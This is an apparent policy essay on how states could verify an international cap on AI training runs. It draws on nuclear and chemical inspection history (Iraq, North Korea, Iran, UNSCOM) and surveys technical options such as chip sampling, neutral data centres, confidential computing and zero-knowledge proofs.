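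Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores, including this one, to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks. This fits the American and Soviet treaties well, but not the case of Iran, which had no right to inspect anybody and accepted inspections under economic pressure. A country that needs foreign chips might accept them for similar reasons, but the United States and China would be much harder to pressure.

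A high score doesn't mean that inspectors would catch a violation. New START scores 56.84, although nobody carried out an inspection under it during roughly its last six years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scores higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets a party send observers to any station on the continent at any time. The scores are somewhat useful for comparing how much negotiators wrote down, but only the record of violations can show what inspectors detected.

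### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards, then worked towards a nuclear weapon for about a decade without the IAEA noticing. Much of the work took place at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, in undeclared buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Baute (2004), in *Timeline IRAQ*, blames the system's design. Governments had assumed members would keep their promises, so the inspectors' job was to check what Iraq declared. Baute ran the agency's Iraq office and had a reputation to defend, but outside analysts largely agree with him on this point.

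National intelligence did little better. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, a chapter of an official American inquiry, American analysts thought in November 1990 that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but learned after the Gulf War that its programme had gone far beyond any intelligence service's estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) reported that allied aircraft did not attack a nuclear site called Furat during the war because planners took it for a general industrial plant.

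After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave the same agency the right to go anywhere and question anyone. Unannounced visits and the analysis of dust collected on cloth swipes soon forced Iraq to admit to parts of the programme. Baute says his colleagues had uncovered most of it well before August 1995, when the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law led Iraq to hand over many documents. They had already destroyed the weapons centre at Al Atheer while Iraq still denied its purpose. The same agency carried out the inspections in both 1990 and 1991, so its wider powers and Iraq's defeat must explain most of the difference in results.

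### What they found in North Korea

The IAEA did better in North Korea, using ordinary safeguards. In May 1992 the government submitted its first declaration, which said it had separated only a small amount of plutonium, roughly 100 grams according to *Presentations by David Albright*. The IAEA recounts that inspectors took samples and found that the declared plutonium did not match the nuclear waste, which suggested that there was undeclared plutonium.

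Plutonium samples can provide evidence that a state can't easily remove. Some plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was last purified. North Korea had described a single round of separation, but the samples indicated several.

American intelligence supplied the other clues. Satellites had identified the suspected separation plant before the inspections began (Los Angeles Times, 1992), and later pictures showed two disguised sites that might hold undeclared waste. North Korea's refusal to open those sites led to the confrontation of 1993. The inspectors had detected a false declaration within months but could not establish how much plutonium was missing.

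### What the Additional Protocol changed

Ordinary safeguards already allowed "special inspections" of undeclared sites, but in practice the agency needed credible evidence of a violation before it could ask for one, so a request amounted to an accusation. The Additional Protocol, a set of optional rules from 1997, was a response to the failure in Iraq. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including research and centrifuge manufacturing, and the agency can ask for access to settle a question without first accusing anyone.

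Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites a Harvard study to count seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Ordinary safeguards missed the secret work in every one except North Korea. Yet no member has acquired a weapon while still in the treaty, and Baker found no attempt to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under safeguards. Inspectors apparently guarded the sites they knew about well but were poor at finding others.

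He found no major failure under the Additional Protocol, but also only one real test. While Iran was applying the protocol, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites and found processed uranium at all of them. That result is encouraging, but a system that missed half of all violations would still pass a single test half the time. The agency is also slow to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating this question for 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force.

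### What governments found by themselves

A fair comparison would need violations that mutual inspectors had the chance to detect, and there are hardly any. Under the three treaties with extensive mutual inspections (INF, START I and New START), Baker found one allegation of serious secret cheating, the American charge that Russia had developed a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Inspections under that treaty had ended years earlier. American intelligence took about five years from the start of the missile's development to make the accusation. Baker still considers that adequate, because Russia had not finished testing the missile by then and had deployed fewer than 100 of them five years later.

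National satellites also exposed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the Soviet Union had built in breach of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Washington told Moscow that it would conclude no further strategic arms agreements until the Soviet Union corrected the violation, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. In this case a single government found the violation and had enough influence to reverse it, although a building the size of a football stadium is easy for a satellite to detect.

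| Violation | Inspection arrangement at the time | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons programme, 1980s | IAEA, declared sites only | Defeat in war, then inspections with wider powers |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium, 1992 | IAEA, declared sites only | The agency's samples, with American satellite pictures |
| Iran's secret facilities, 2002 | IAEA, declared sites only | An opposition group and national intelligence |
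| Syria's reactor, 2007 | IAEA, declared sites only | National intelligence |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 | None | American satellites |
| Soviet biological weapons | None | Defectors |
| Russia's banned missile, 2014 | Mutual inspections had ended | American intelligence |

Nobody can calculate a detection rate for mutual inspections from this record. Perhaps the inspections deterred the two governments from cheating on a large scale, or perhaps neither wanted to. The IAEA has a worse record partly because it monitored far more states, including several whose leaders badly wanted nuclear weapons.

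Baker finds that tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only lead in Iran, North Korea and Syria, three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities. The fourth was Iraq, after the war. He found no case in which the IAEA's own routine work was the main lead to a secret site. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) credits an opposition group with exposing Iran's programme in 2002, but some analysts whom Baker cites think American intelligence had already told the IAEA.

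Mutual treaties divided the work in much the same way. American and Soviet inspectors visited declared sites, while their governments used satellites and spies to look for secret ones. Both models have therefore depended on national intelligence for the hardest part of the job, finding secret sites.

### What an inspection adds to a tip

National intelligence agencies can also report violations that don't exist. In October 2002 American agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of their evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but the WMD Commission found that analysts had dismissed this. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the analysts took it for a cover story.

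IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The following March, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the agency's head told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and no such programme existed. According to Hymans (2014), poor intelligence had already sent the agency's inspectors on "wild goose chases" in Iraq in the years after 1993.

A little arithmetic shows why a tip and an inspection work better together. In the earlier example, two governments with thresholds of 10 and 80 per cent disagreed about evidence that made a violation 30 per cent likely. Suppose that evidence is a tip, and inspectors then visit the site with a test that comes back positive in 90 per cent of real violations and in 5 per cent of innocent cases. After a positive result, the probability of a violation is

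(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89,

which is above both thresholds. After a negative result, it falls to about 0.04, below both. The inspection settles the dispute either way, as long as the two governments accept that the test is as accurate as the inspectors claim.

### Chips instead of uranium

Some of this carries over to AI quite well. Baker suggests that inspectors could choose chips at random from a declared list and ask to see them. Suppose a state has declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors check 300, the chance that at least one of those is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The missing chips would need nearly ten months to complete a run at the cap used earlier, so two such checks a year would probably be enough to detect the move before the run finished. National officials and international staff could carry out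 these checks equally well.

It is harder to find out what the chips have done. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can pick up on a cloth long afterwards, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Suppose the best available test of a suspected data centre detected half of all forbidden runs and gave a false alarm in 20 per cent of innocent cases. If a tip had again made a violation 30 per cent likely, a positive result would raise the figure to 52 per cent and a negative one would lower it to 21 per cent. Both figures lie between the two governments' thresholds, so the governments would still disagree after the inspection, and a better test would help more than a different inspector.

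The test is harder to design for chips because they are dual-use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, since a centrifuge plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, but inspectors can measure how far the uranium has been enriched. A cap on the size of training runs would give inspectors of data centres something similar to measure. If the agreement instead banned models with dangerous abilities, inspectors would have to judge what a model could do. The aluminium tubes show the risk of leaving that judgment to a rival's analysts, so an inspectorate with an agreed test seems the better choice for civilian data centres.

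For military chips, there is a better precedent for governments checking one another. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases, whereas IAEA safeguards do not cover the nuclear powers' weapons programmes.

Neither arrangement adapts easily to rapid change. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that procedures from 1997 still largely work for chemical weapons, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The IAEA took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to produce the Additional Protocol, or three to twelve such cycles, and each state then had to decide whether to accept it. Two governments can move faster. At Votkinsk, they agreed on new procedures for the X-ray machine within a month of the dispute, although either could have refused.

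An inspectorate can also adapt quickly if its original mandate is broad enough. After 1991 the IAEA concluded that its existing agreements allowed it to take environmental samples and to demand design information earlier, and it began doing both without a new treaty. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system with flexible powers. A government might reasonably worry about how far those powers could extend.

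### Finding people who can do the job

Lilienthal's consultants doubted in 1946 that good scientists would want a career in policing, and AI salaries make the problem worse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They cite no source for these figures, but even the lowest engineer's salary they give is almost four times the highest inspector's salary.

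Finding the money is possible. A hundred engineers at a million dollars each would cost $100 million a year, two-thirds of the roughly $150 million that the IAEA had for verification in 2022. Keeping the engineers might be harder. The chemical weapons organisation limits its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. Baute writes that after turnover at the end of 1993, only the leader of the IAEA's Iraq team knew its earlier work. Staff turned over again before the 2002 inspections, but by then the team had databases to rely on.

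Governments that inspect each other have the same problem, since their civil servants don't earn $3 million either. They do have intelligence agencies with technical staff, and they could borrow engineers from companies. But a Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to welcome an engineer on loan from an American competitor, because he could take what he saw back to his employer.

Many tasks don't need such an expert. The inspectors at Votkinsk could do much of their work by measuring the length of a missile stage, and someone with a few weeks' training could check serial numbers on chips. Inspectors do need specialists to examine training records or test a model's abilities. In Iraq, the IAEA started with three professionals and asked member states to lend the expertise it lacked. An AI inspectorate could do the same, but most qualified people would probably come from the United States and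 China, the two countries it most needed to inspect.

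## Whether international inspectors can be impartial, and who controls them

A government that calls an international inspector biased may mean one of three things: the inspector takes orders from another government, the rules favour some states, or the accused state has no way to contest the inspector's mistakes. An AI inspectorate that borrowed its experts from the US and Chinese governments would risk the first problem. Arms control has run into all three, and a remedy for one often does nothing to solve the others.

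### Inspectors on loan

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, known as UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. (The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.) UNSCOM had to start within weeks and had little money, so it borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which went on paying their salaries. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane, with pilots.

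Iraq hid documents and equipment from the inspectors. From about 1996, UNSCOM used equipment from friendly governments to listen to Iraqi radio traffic and find out how Iraq was doing this. The Iraqi units that hid the documents also guarded Saddam Hussein, so a recording that helped UNSCOM could also help anyone who wanted to kill him. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had tried to use the inspections for their own purposes, including tracking Saddam's movements.

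In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq. In March the Post added that American technicians had hidden listening devices in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Richard Butler, the Australian who then led UNSCOM, denied letting it spy for Washington. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back.

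The Security Council replaced it a year later with UNMOVIC. Its inspectors were UN employees, bound by the ban on outside instructions that Hammarskjöld had defended in 1961. The UN paid their salaries out of Iraqi oil revenue. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted tips from intelligence services but insisted that UNMOVIC give them no information in return. The IAEA's Statute contains a similar ban, though governments still lend the agency some specialists and pay their salaries.

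A ban on instructions from governments probably wouldn't have kept the listening devices out of Iraq, because the people who installed them were deceiving UNSCOM. Such a ban mainly helps against ordinary pressure. An inspector on loan from a ministry depends on it for his next promotion, while a UN employee has less reason to care what his government thinks. Stopping a deliberate spy requires colleagues who can open the equipment and recognise what doesn't belong there. An AI inspectorate with one American expert on monitoring hardware, and nobody able to check his work, would be as vulnerable to spying as UNSCOM was.

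### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, and for them the safeguards that bind every other member are voluntary. In return, Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspector, and all five still have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so its obligations don't bind them.

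The IAEA's Board also favours states with advanced nuclear technology. The outgoing Board fills 13 of the 35 seats mainly on that basis, and the agency's member states elect the rest. An AI agency with the same arrangement would reserve seats for the United States and China, which would bring knowledge that other states lack but would also have the most to hide.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) grades six existing arrangements, including the IAEA, as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria from political theory. The IAEA gets "adequate" for legitimacy, because nearly every state has consented to it by treaty and members receive access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange. It gets only "strained" for non-domination, meaning that those affected can contest decisions on paper but face serious obstacles in practice. Rost gives three reasons: the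 five nuclear powers keep the weapons they deny to others, politics in the Security Council limits the agency's independence, and states can decline the more intrusive inspections of the Additional Protocol.

The last reason is odd, because a state that can decline an inspection has more control over the inspectors, not less. The right to decline is a problem for the state's neighbours, who may have to live beside a secret weapons programme, and Rost counts both the state and its neighbours as affected parties. The grades are also one person's judgment, and Rost warns that other analysts might well disagree about where "adequate" ends and "strained" begins. Still, it seems right that broad consent can coexist with weak control. A government may willingly join a treaty because the alternatives are worse, then find that it has little say in how others enforce it.

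### Iran against the IAEA

On 31 May 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, reported to the Board on uranium traces from places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Iran replied within three days, and the IAEA circulated the reply to all members as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June the Board ruled that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, in a resolution the IAEA published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). According to the German broadcaster DW, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 governments abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 of the 35 members in favour.

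The two documents disagree on almost everything except that the uranium particles exist.

| Issue | The Board | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium particles at undeclared sites | Iran has given no technically credible explanation | Sabotage is the most likely cause |
| Quality of the evidence | The inspectors' work is professional, independent and impartial | The main findings come from Israel, which has killed Iranian scientists |
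| Activities before the early 2000s | Iran has still not accounted for some of the material | The Board closed the matter in December 2015 |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | A serious concern, since no other state without nuclear weapons makes highly enriched uranium | The treaty does not forbid it, and inspectors were monitoring it |

The case against Iran rests partly on particles from the agency's own samples, which weakens Iran's complaint about Israeli intelligence. Sabotage is conceivable, given Israel's past operations in Iran, but Iran offered only "clues" from its security services and a promise of further documents. Its complaint about procedure is more convincing. Iran says the report contained several new claims, including one about matching particles from two sites, that the agency had not raised with it before publication. If that is true, the agency made a serious charge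 without first hearing Iran's response.

No outside judge examined either complaint. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which Iran's follows, sends most disputes to a panel of three arbitrators, but it exempts any Board finding that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The Board made that finding too on 12 June. The Board could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly agreed, but governments that have just won a vote have little reason to question their right to hold it.

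Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. These dates come from Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board passed another resolution in November.

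In June 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to declare that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran's ambassador replied that the bombing had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the report but lost by 11 votes to 2, Tabnak reported. They could not veto the discussion because the decision was procedural, but either can still veto any penalty.

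By late November neither side had changed its position. Iran, China and Russia told the Board that inspections could fully resume only once the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible assurances that they would not recur. This account comes from *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, published by Al-Manar, a Lebanese channel that belongs to Hezbollah, Iran's ally. Iran's mission in Vienna called the Board's findings "ultra vires" (beyond its legal powers) in a post quoted in Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*. Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The agency cannot confirm what has become of some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, though this doesn't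 prove that Iran has diverted it.

Iranian officials accuse Grossi himself of bias. Dawn reported that one of them, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote in June 2026 that Grossi was entirely at the disposal of the United States and the West and had never condemned the attacks. This accusation goes too far, because Grossi's November report repeats his view that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, though he stated this as a general principle.

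The more serious objection is that the United States voted in the Board on a country it had bombed. Under the 1925 rule that no one may judge their own case, it would have had to stand aside. The outcome would have been the same, since the vote would still have been 19 to 3 without the United States and the three European countries that proposed the September resolution with it. But the American vote gave Iran an argument that the Board could have avoided without changing the outcome.

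Future inspections may suffer more than Grossi's reputation. A state that has declared its sites and then seen them bombed will hesitate to declare more, even if the attackers learned nothing from the inspectors. Data centres are large, fragile and easy to find once somebody has listed them. An AI treaty should therefore specify what happens to a state's duties if another party attacks a declared site. For example, it could suspend visits for a fixed period while inspectors keep their right to records.

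### Who can order an inspection

The agency's own officials began Iran's case, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member government begin one by demanding a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The test-ban treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, would instead require at least 30 of its council's 51 members to approve an inspection before it could go ahead.

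The accused state keeps some protection after the vote. It can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. It may then cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off its computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way. This works tolerably well for a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the pipes and the soil. An AI treaty could not copy that rule, because the computers at a data centre are the evidence inspectors would need to examine.

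No government appears to have demanded a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although members have accused one another of keeping or using chemical weapons. Governments may hold back because the accuser might have to reveal how it knows, because inspectors who arrive late or search the wrong building might clear a guilty state, and because the accused can retaliate with a demand of its own. In Syria, which joined in 2013, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons investigated chemical attacks through special missions instead. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that verification shouldn't depend on a state's willingness to accuse another.

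Accusing another government also harms the accuser, while all members benefit if a violation is exposed. Suppose that exposing a violation is worth 1 unit to each of the Convention's 193 members, and that the accuser loses 2 units through damaged relations. Together the members would want an inspection whenever the probability of a violation exceeded 2 ÷ 193, or about 1 per cent. But no single member would request one, because it would lose 2 units and gain at most 1.

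For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers. If monitoring data showed an unexplained pattern of computation, an inspection would follow without anyone having to make an accusation. The same evidence would lead to the same inspection in Texas and in Guizhou, which would be fairer. But the people who set the trigger would have a lot of power, and even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. If 1,000 data centres were each checked automatically once a day, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would cause about one needless inspection a day. The agency would have to filter the alarms, which would bring back some of the discretion that the triggers were meant to remove.

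### States outside the bargain

When governments inspect each other, nobody claims that the inspectors are neutral. The host knows that they take instructions from their own government, so a scandal like UNSCOM's is very unlikely. The rules can bind both parties equally, and either party can contest a finding by refusing to accept it in the joint commission. This protects each party well against domination by the other, but it is a poor way to find out who is right.

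When two governments inspect each other, other countries have no inspectors, no data and no vote. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed lists of their missiles, but other governments saw little more than the totals. This was tolerable because the treaty limited only American and Russian weapons. A cap on AI training would probably have to apply to more countries, since developers could otherwise move their work abroad.

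Governments that verify one another can also share their findings with other countries. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and any member could obtain copies of the photographs from any flight. A small country could study pictures it could not have afforded to take. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and the smaller members lost the flights over Russia because of a dispute between the two largest. The United States and China could share the results of an AI agreement in the same way, but the countries that relied on those results would have no way to keep the agreement in force.

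Poorer countries start from a weak position. According to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is writing about restrictions on openly released models, and argues that rules designed for countries with plenty of computing power may make other countries more dependent on foreign infrastructure and regulation without making anyone safer.

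Verification could have the same effect. Suppose Kenya buys chips with a built-in monitor that the American and Chinese governments have approved. If the monitor stops a Kenyan project by mistake, Kenya can't examine the design, look at the evidence or vote to change the rule. Kenya would still gain if the cap prevented a catastrophe, but it would gain just as much under a system that gave it a hearing.

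An international agency would not automatically do better. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that people can contest an authority's power only if they can tell when it has acted arbitrarily. The paper is about a superintelligent system governing humans, but a ministry with no AI specialists faces a milder version of the problem. It may have a vote on the agency's council and a right to appeal, yet be unable to tell whether the agency's analysis is sound. Several countries in this position could share a technical office to examine the agency's findings. The office would cost little compared with the inspections and might be worth more to them than extra seats on the council.

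### Controls and their price

Some controls reduce the danger an agency poses to the states it inspects without making it more dependent on them, but others put governments back in control of it.

Allowing appeals to independent judges would take away almost none of an inspectorate's independence. A panel could have told Iran whether the IAEA's Board was free to reopen questions that it had closed in 2015, and whether the inspectors should have disclosed their evidence earlier. But judges would want the accused government to see the evidence, and a spy agency that expected this would stop sending tips. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by allowing a tip to justify a visit but requiring every finding to rest on what the inspectors had measured or copied themselves. Some governments would get away with cheating, particularly since a training run may leave few traces. That seems acceptable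 in return for findings that a hostile government can't dismiss as its enemy's work.

Publishing the methods is easier still. A state that knows how the inspectors calculate unexplained chip-hours can check the figure and point out errors. States that cheat could study the methods too, so the agency would keep secret which sites it planned to visit and when. It could also show a draft finding to the accused state and publish the state's reply with the final version. In June 2025 the IAEA circulated Iran's reply, but only after the report had come out.

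The seven-year limit on employment at the chemical weapons organisation stops officials from building up personal power, but it also makes them think about their next job. Under the same limit, an AI inspectorate of 100 would lose about 14 inspectors each year. Many would look for work at the laboratories they had been inspecting, or in a government that wanted to know what they had seen. A single longer term of, say, ten or twelve years, followed by a paid ban on working for anyone they had inspected, would protect their independence better, though it would be expensive at AI salaries.

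Many safeguards agreements, including Iran's, let the state reject individual inspectors. Iran calls this a sovereign right and describes its use of it as minor. A government can use the right to keep out a suspected spy, but it can also remove the inspectors who know its programme best, which gives those who remain a reason to avoid offending the government. Some courts let each side reject a fixed number of jurors without giving reasons. Under a similar rule for inspectors, a state that had used up its rejections would have to convince a judge before it could reject anyone else.

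A limited mandate best protects states against an agency that wants to expand, as long as inspectors remain free to look beyond declared sites, which the IAEA could seldom do before 1991. But the rules for ending a mandate can let a single government control the inspectors without giving them an order. UNSCOM's mandate had no end date, so any permanent member of the Security Council could keep it going by vetoing a decision to close it. If the mandate had expired unless the Council renewed it, any permanent member could have ended it by vetoing renewal. Renewal every few years by a large majority, with no vetoes, would avoid both outcomes.

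Inspectors' independence also depends on who funds them. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and an agency that depends on one government for that much will think carefully before offending it. UNMOVIC was funded from oil sales, so it did not depend on donors' goodwill. An AI inspectorate could collect a small charge on advanced chips. A charge of 0.1 per cent on annual sales of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. The inspectorate's income would then rise with the number of chips it had to monitor, and no finance ministry could cut it off after an unwelcome report.

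## Whether technical design can replace trust in the inspector

Appeals, longer terms and independent funding are all meant to make inspectors more trustworthy. Engineers hope instead to reduce how much anyone has to trust inspectors. In Iraq, UNSCOM's leaders did not know what American technicians had put into its camera system. If UNSCOM and Iraq had both been able to examine every part of that system and everything it sent, it would have mattered much less who employed the technicians.

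With AI too, if the American and Chinese governments can each satisfy themselves that a device measures what it should and sends nothing else, officials from either government or an international agency could install it. Harack and colleagues suggest that this might even settle the question of who checks the inspectors, as long as several competent parties examine the device.

### How much a check gives away

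The reason to try technical design is the tradeoff between transparency and security. According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of this tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the verifier sees beyond what it needs, and how much its spies already know. A check that showed only compliance would involve no tradeoff, even at a secret military site, nor would one that revealed only what the verifier's spies already knew.

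Most inspections reveal much more than whether the rules were followed. Someone who comes to count missiles at a base also sees how the base is laid out and guarded. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors partly because they would have had to enter civilian biotechnology companies, where they might have learned trade secrets. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk revealed much less. The equivalent for a data centre would be a program that reads a full record of the chips' activity and reports only whether that activity broke the rules.

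The Prover would also prefer to hand over its records late, because secrets lose value with age, while the Verifier wants them at once. A forbidden run may last only a month, so a Verifier that received the records three months late would learn of the violation only after the run had ended.

Armed forces also don't want a rival to know where their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting these chips in sealed shipping containers. After both sides had examined the contents, the Prover could take the container anywhere, and the container would keep reporting that the seal was intact and the chips were following the rules. The researchers call the idea speculative. It would also be awkward in practice, because if a chip failed, the Prover would have to do without it or bring the whole container back for another inspection.

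### The neutral data centre

The main design uses two sites: the Prover's own data centre and a second one in a neutral country, under the control of that country or an international institution. Nothing would normally enter or leave the neutral centre unless both the Prover and the Verifier agreed. As Harack and colleagues describe it, a check would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers from both sides inspect the buildings and hardware at both sites. Cameras and other sensors then show whether anyone has changed anything.
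2. When the Prover trains or runs a model at home, equipment on the site computes a short string of characters from the code, data and results. The Verifier receives only this string, called a cryptographic commitment.
3. The Prover later sends the full record to the neutral centre in encrypted form. The machines there compute the string again, and if the Prover has altered the record, the two strings won't match.
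4. The Verifier supplies its tests. Both sides inspect the test code, and the Prover can refuse a test that would expose a secret.
5. The tests run on the full record. Both governments learn whether it passed or failed, and nothing else leaves the building.
6. The centre deletes the Prover's data.

The commitment string doesn't reveal the record to the Verifier, but it prevents the Prover from later producing a different record that fits it.

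The Verifier doesn't have to check every record. Suppose each one covers the same amount of chip time. In the earlier example, a state with a million chips needed about 0.8 per cent of a year's chip time for a run at the cap. If 0.8 per cent of its records were false, a random sample of 373 would contain at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.992^373 ≈ 0.95.

The sample would be the same size whether there were a million records or a billion. The harder part is making sure the records cover everything the chips did and that the Verifier can recognise a false record.

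Even a pass-or-fail result reveals some information. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility out of about a million. Harack and colleagues imagine a test of whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, from which a rival would learn how to hide from the model. The Prover would therefore want the right to read the tests and a limit on their number.

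But a Prover that has read the tests can prepare for them. Harack and colleagues would solve this by keeping the centre's machinery open to inspection and some of the test questions secret. The Prover would then have to accept questions it hadn't seen, perhaps after experts from a neutral country had reviewed them. The two governments would have to bargain over each test, and Harack and colleagues admit they don't know what the outcome would be.

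### Computing on data that nobody can read

Normally, whoever controls a computer can read the data it is processing. The neutral centre would use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. Before sending any data, each party gets a fingerprint of the program running on the machine, signed with a secret key built into the hardware. If the fingerprint matches the code that both parties approved, they send their data. The Prover's model and the Verifier's questions can then be on the same machine without either government seeing the other's.

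Nvidia already sells AI chips with confidential computing, but Harack and colleagues warned in 2025 that a capable state might find flaws in it, and that Nvidia had not designed the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The guards and cameras at the neutral centre would have to make up for these weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes confidential computing as suitable for limited checks on a single chip, but not for following a full training run of a leading model.

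A zero-knowledge proof would remove any need to trust the Prover's hardware. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. Your friend hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, your friend can be almost sure that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

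In the same way, a Prover might one day prove that a declared training run stayed below the cap without revealing its code or data, and any government could check the proof on its own computer. This would be close to ideal but is a long way off. Harack and colleagues found that the proofs need enormous computation, and that many questions about AI may not suit such proofs. In April 2026 Ansari still put cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 hardware methods he assessed. Even a perfect proof about declared runs would not cover any chips that the Prover had hidden.

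### Checking the checking equipment

Confidential computing shifts some of the trust from the inspector to the company that made the chip. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine them all without destroying the chip, or to prove that two chips are identical. Rivals could watch the chips being made, but manufacturers guard their methods closely. So China would have to believe that a chip from an American company did only what the company claimed, and the United States would have the same difficulty with a chip from Huawei.

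One option is to monitor the cables entering and leaving a data centre instead of the AI chips inside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute commitments, a kind of fingerprint, for all data going in or out and send only these to the Verifier. Each side would have to trust some of the components, but no processor would have to be trusted by both. A simple optical splitter in the cable to the Verifier would give the Prover a copy of everything sent, so the Prover could confirm that no secrets were leaving with the commitments. The two sides would jointly generate any random numbers the device needed, so neither could choose them.

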